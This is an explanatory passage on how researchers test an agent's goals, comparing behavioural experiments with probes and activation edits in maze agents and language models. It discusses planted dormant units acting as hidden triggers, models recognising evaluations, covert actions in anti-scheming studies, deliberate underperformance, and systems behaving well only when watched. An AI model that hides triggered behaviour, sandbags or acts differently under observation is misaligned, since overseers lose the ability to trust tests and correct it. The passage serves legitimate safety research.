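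External experiments are also better for testing whether the mouse values cheese for its own sake, through devaluation and the cuts of the agency test. The edits to the maze and Sokoban agents changed where an agent went, not how much it valued reaching that place. To test value internally, an edit would have to change how much water the mouse gives up for cheese without changing where the mouse thinks the cheese is.

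External experiments can provide evidence about representation. Suppose the experimenter lets the mouse glimpse the cheese, then covers it and pushes the mouse to another tile, much as Déletang and colleagues did in their memory game. If the mouse still finds the cheese, its latent state must carry the location, and the mouse must be using it. The experiment doesn't show which activations hold the location, so testing a claim about particular activations requires editing them.

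Neither kind of experiment can establish what the mouse will do in an untested maze. If one representation drives the mouse's choice in every tested maze, we have some reason to expect it to do so in other mazes with similar inputs. If the mouse pursues a previously unseen goal in even one environment, that is strong evidence that it has the goal, but no number of tests without that behavior can rule the goal out.

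### Two agents that differ only where nobody looked

Bellot and colleagues construct a case in which two agents behave identically throughout training but differently afterwards. Their medical AI will later treat patients taking a second drug that has changed their blood pressure. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of patient. The table shows which treatments cure each kind, in training and on the second drug, according to two models the AI might have learned.

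| Kind of patient | In training | On the drug, first model | On the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| Recovery rate with treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Recovery rate with treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

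Kinds 1 and 4 already have the relevant blood pressure, so the drug doesn't affect them and the two models must match on those kinds. The models can differ on the other three. An AI with either model prefers treatment 1 in training. Once patients take the drug, an AI with the first model keeps choosing treatment 1 and an AI with the second switches to treatment 0.

Testing both AIs on patients who take the drug would immediately tell them apart. But two other models could make the same predictions about the drug but different ones about a change of diet, so each new test still leaves some models that it can't distinguish. Looking inside the network might help if it already contains a prediction about patients on the drug, but it may not. Bellot and colleagues use their models as mathematical descriptions that fit the AI's behavior, and make no claim about how its network works.

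### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a rare input or condition that switches on behavior the agent otherwise never shows. If the condition comes up in a share $f$ of test runs, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-f)^n$$

A condition that occurs on average once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of never occurring in 1,000 test runs and a 5% chance of never occurring in 3,000. But if the trigger is one particular eight-digit number, a random number matches it once in 100 million tries, so 3,000 runs will almost certainly not include it. Tests that never trigger the behavior therefore support a claim only about runs drawn in the same way as the tests.

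Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built dormant machinery of this sort into four language models. Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to one layer, $u$ is a fixed direction, and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any of their test prompts. If that largest value is 4.0 and $b$ is 4.2, the unit's output is zero on every test prompt, but it would be 1 if something pushed $u \cdot x$ up to 5.2. The models' decisions on the test prompts stayed the same, so nobody could have found the units by running those prompts again.

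These experiments switch the units on by editing activations rather than by using an unusual prompt. The study therefore shows that a network can contain units that stay inactive in every test, but it doesn't show that any text would activate them. An ordinary probe wouldn't find such units either, because it is trained on recorded activations, and theirs never vary.

### Inability that looks like indifference

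The grid agent that missed northern pills may not have wanted them or may not have known how to reach them. Arghal and colleagues treat an agent's capabilities as a confounder for any measure of its goals. They gave their language model a map of the whole grid partly for this reason. When models can see only part of a grid, even the most advanced ones often backtrack needlessly, and it is hard to tell weak ability from a weak goal.

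One control is to check whether the agent uses the same skill for something else. If a mouse ignores cheese behind a lever but presses an identical lever for water, it can press levers. It may still not know the cheese is there, so the experimenter also has to show it the cheese being put behind the lever. Probes can help because if the decoded map puts the cheese in the wrong place, a failure to reach it is weak evidence of what the mouse wants.

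### Agents that recognise a test

All of these external experiments assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would in a real situation. A language model may notice that it is being tested and behave well because somebody is watching, behave badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, or deliberately underperform.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests when asked. Twelve models read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live product. Each transcript's score is the share of answers that indicated an evaluation. The researchers report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect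 recognition gives 1. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Needham and colleagues reported up to 0.83 in 2025, but they used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure progress.

Some of this success could come from features that have little to do with testing. Among the evaluation transcripts, 76% are chats and the rest are longer tasks with tools. Only 56% of the real transcripts are chats. A model that labelled every chat an evaluation would get an AUROC of about 0.60. The writing style of the model in the transcript also matters. Every judge rated conversations with one Claude model as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models, and the identity of the transcript's model explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

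Asking the question may make a model suspicious. This has little effect on AUROC if the suspicion raises all scores about equally, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. Dishonest answers could still distort it, and Li and colleagues did not test for them. They treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, and did not measure whether models act on what they notice.

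Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models represent with what they write. For each layer of each model, they computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations between 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the direction separated real user prompts from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, but at some layers it did worse than chance. Another model graded 3,000 answers from each of the six models, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested.

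The probe's rating of how test-like a prompt was did not reliably predict whether a model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction gave a higher one. Yet in three of the models, mentions of testing became more common when the researchers pushed the activations toward the "evaluator" side. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one, but a probe score doesn't establish that it has.

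The most direct evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Inserting or removing sentences such as "This might be an alignment test" in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Such sentences also became more common without safety training, rising from 2% to 20.6% of cases in one run that trained only capabilities.

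The same study trained models against covert actions, and the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI warns that better recognition of tests may have contributed. Stated awareness of being tested rose only from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3. If both rates describe similar runs, that increase could account for at most about 2 points of the 12.6-point drop, but unstated awareness could account for more.

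An experimenter can also tell a model what kind of situation it is in. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) did this with harmful requests and 35 models, and found significant changes in 21 of 140 comparisons. Calling a request hypothetical raised compliance by up to 30 percentage points in a few models. Calling it real lowered compliance by about 5 or 6 points, and so did calling it graded. A model that behaves well only when watched should refuse more often when it expects a grade than when it believes the request is real. These averages show no sign of that, but they don't rule it out, because a model may not believe the label.

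### Information that the network holds but doesn't use

Internal experiments can also mislead. A probe may find information that later layers never use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe may also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property of interest.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a probe that detects truth in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They instructed the model to answer factual questions falsely and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. They then ranked the features by how much weight the probe gives them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

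| Features removed | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27%, depending on the number removed |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Removing the features that only the probe relied on mostly changed the probe's reading rather than the answers. Some of this contrast is expected, because the researchers had selected the features in the top row partly for their influence on the answer. The contrast was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Still, an experimenter who read only the probe's weights would have picked mostly the wrong features.

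### Edits that succeed by the wrong route

An edit avoids this problem but creates others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching can easily produce a state that the network never enters by itself. Suppose a network's natural activations for cheese fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. One run gives the point $(1, 0)$ and another gives $(0, 1)$. If we take the first coordinate from the first run and the second from the other, we get $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the center, even though each coordinate is normal by itself. They also found that three common methods of editing real networks moved activations away from their natural range.

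An internal edit that puts the network in an unnatural state is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the layer's output doesn't change. The edit is harmful when the unnatural state switches on a part of the network that plays no role in normal runs, because the agent may then do exactly what the experimenter predicted for a reason unrelated to how it normally decides.

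Liu and Chen planted their silent units to find out how often this happens and whether anyone could tell. In one task, a model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and an edit is meant to switch the answer. The researchers could turn the planted units off, so they knew which edits depended on them. For the three kinds of planted unit whose activity was easiest to see, 81% to 100% of the successful edits that an optimisation method found on this task relied mostly on those units.

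Checking whether the edited state looks normal didn't expose edits that worked by the wrong route. On the same task, these edits were, if anything, closer to natural activations than edits that worked by the right route. A better check holds every later unit within the range it shows in normal runs and measures how much of the effect disappears. This check worked well when a planted unit pushed individual activations out of range, but it was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

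In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted units, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range activity. In an unmodified Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, about 30% did for one kind of edit, which the researchers had barred from using the directions that normally carry the answer. Ordinary edits may therefore be fairly safe, but the check would miss the unusual combinations in these models too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends relying on four results together. Patching should restore the behavior, removing the component should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

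### What justifies a label

An edit can show that a direction in the network affects the agent's behavior without showing what the direction represents. To call it "the location of the cheese", we have to know that the activation along it changes when the cheese moves and doesn't change when only the lamp moves. The label of an internal feature therefore usually depends on an external experiment.

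In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a robot policy's representations to predict how much of a task remained, and it explained 95% of the variation. They then changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple, while the camera images still showed the robot moving the pear. The probe's prediction barely changed, even though the robot was no longer making progress on the instructed task. The probe had apparently learned to predict progress from the images alone. A second probe, also trained on examples with changed instructions, did respond to such changes but explained only 33% of the variation in ordinary runs.

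The researchers also tested whether the policy uses the signal. They pushed the activations along the probe's weights, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent, until the probe's reading had shifted by 0.2. They then compared the robot's actions with the actions that belong to that later stage of the task. The edited actions were very different, and the shift had vanished by the next layer. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the progress signal can be read from the policy but can't be used to steer it. However, they made the edit with the probe that had ignored the instruction, so a similar edit with the second probe might have a different result. Their method of comparison is still valuable because it requires an edit to have the same effect as the real change.

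### Combining the two kinds of experiment

Suppose we have trained an artificial mouse in mazes where a lamp always stood beside the cheese. We put the cheese and the lamp in different places, and the mouse goes to the cheese, which suggests that it pursues cheese. We then find a direction in its network from which a probe can read the cheese's location, and hypothesize that the mouse uses this direction to decide where to go. If so, editing the direction from "right" to "left" in a simple corridor should send the mouse left, while an equally large random edit should not.

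The joint test takes place in a new maze with a north arm and a west arm. The direct way west is blocked, so the mouse has to start by walking east and go round. We put the cheese in the north arm and edit the network so that it represents cheese in the west arm. If both hypotheses are true, the mouse should take the detour and arrive in the west arm, as it would if the cheese were really there. To compare the two, we calculate

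$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{edit}} - P_0}{P_{\text{real}} - P_0}$$

where each $P$ is the share of runs that end in the west arm: $P_0$ without any change, $P_{\text{real}}$ with the cheese moved there, and $P_{\text{edit}}$ with the edit. If these shares are 0.02, 0.92 and 0.83, then $\rho = 0.9$, so the edit reproduces 90% of the effect of moving the cheese. If $P_{\text{real}}$ is also close to zero, the mouse can't or won't go west even for real cheese, and the edit has not had a fair test.

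| Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| With the two apart, the mouse goes to the lamp | The mouse pursues cheese |
| In the corridor, the edit lasts but the choice doesn't change | The mouse relies on this direction to choose |
| In the new maze, real cheese leads to the detour, but the edit sends the mouse into the western wall | The direction represents a place (it may represent a movement) |
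| In the new maze, the mouse ignores real cheese in the west arm, although it takes the same detour for water | The pursuit of cheese extends to this maze |
| The edit works, but not if later activations have to stay within their normal ranges | The edit works by the mouse's normal route |
| A yellow ball activates the direction and attracts the mouse as strongly as cheese does | "Cheese" is the right name for the direction and for the goal |

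If the joint prediction fails, at least one assumption behind it is false, and the run with real cheese helps to show which. A mouse that takes the detour for real cheese but not after the edit may still pursue cheese using a different representation. Mini and colleagues made part of this comparison with their maze agent, and found that real cheese on a square attracted the agent better than an edit that represented cheese there. Even if the joint prediction held perfectly, it would take a devaluation test to establish whether the mouse values cheese for itself.

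### Whether behavior is the final test

One argument for treating behavior as the final test is that claims about an agent's internals already depend on it. Editing a network gives evidence about the agent's goal only because the agent then acts differently, and the label of a feature depends on how the feature responds to changes in the environment. If two agents would act alike in every possible environment, the differences between their networks would not matter in practice to the people who rely on them. Bellot and colleagues discuss beliefs in a similar way. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps us predict the bear's behavior whatever goes on in its head.

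Arghal and colleagues argue that behavior alone can't be enough to identify an agent's goal. They accept that external experiments could in principle do so if the agent saw everything, always chose the best action and generalized perfectly to new environments, and if the experimenter could design those environments freely. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They also note that a system with the wrong goal might behave well in a test because doing so serves that goal.

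These arguments are largely compatible, because one is about every possible environment and the other is about the environments that somebody has tested. An agent's behavior in every possible environment would settle any question about what it will do, but nobody can observe all of that behavior. Internal evidence is most useful for suggesting which untested environment to try next. For example, an experimenter who found one of Liu and Chen's silent units could search for an input that pushes the unit over its threshold, then run the model on that input. If the model misbehaved, that behavior would be the decisive evidence, and repeating the old tests would never have produced it.
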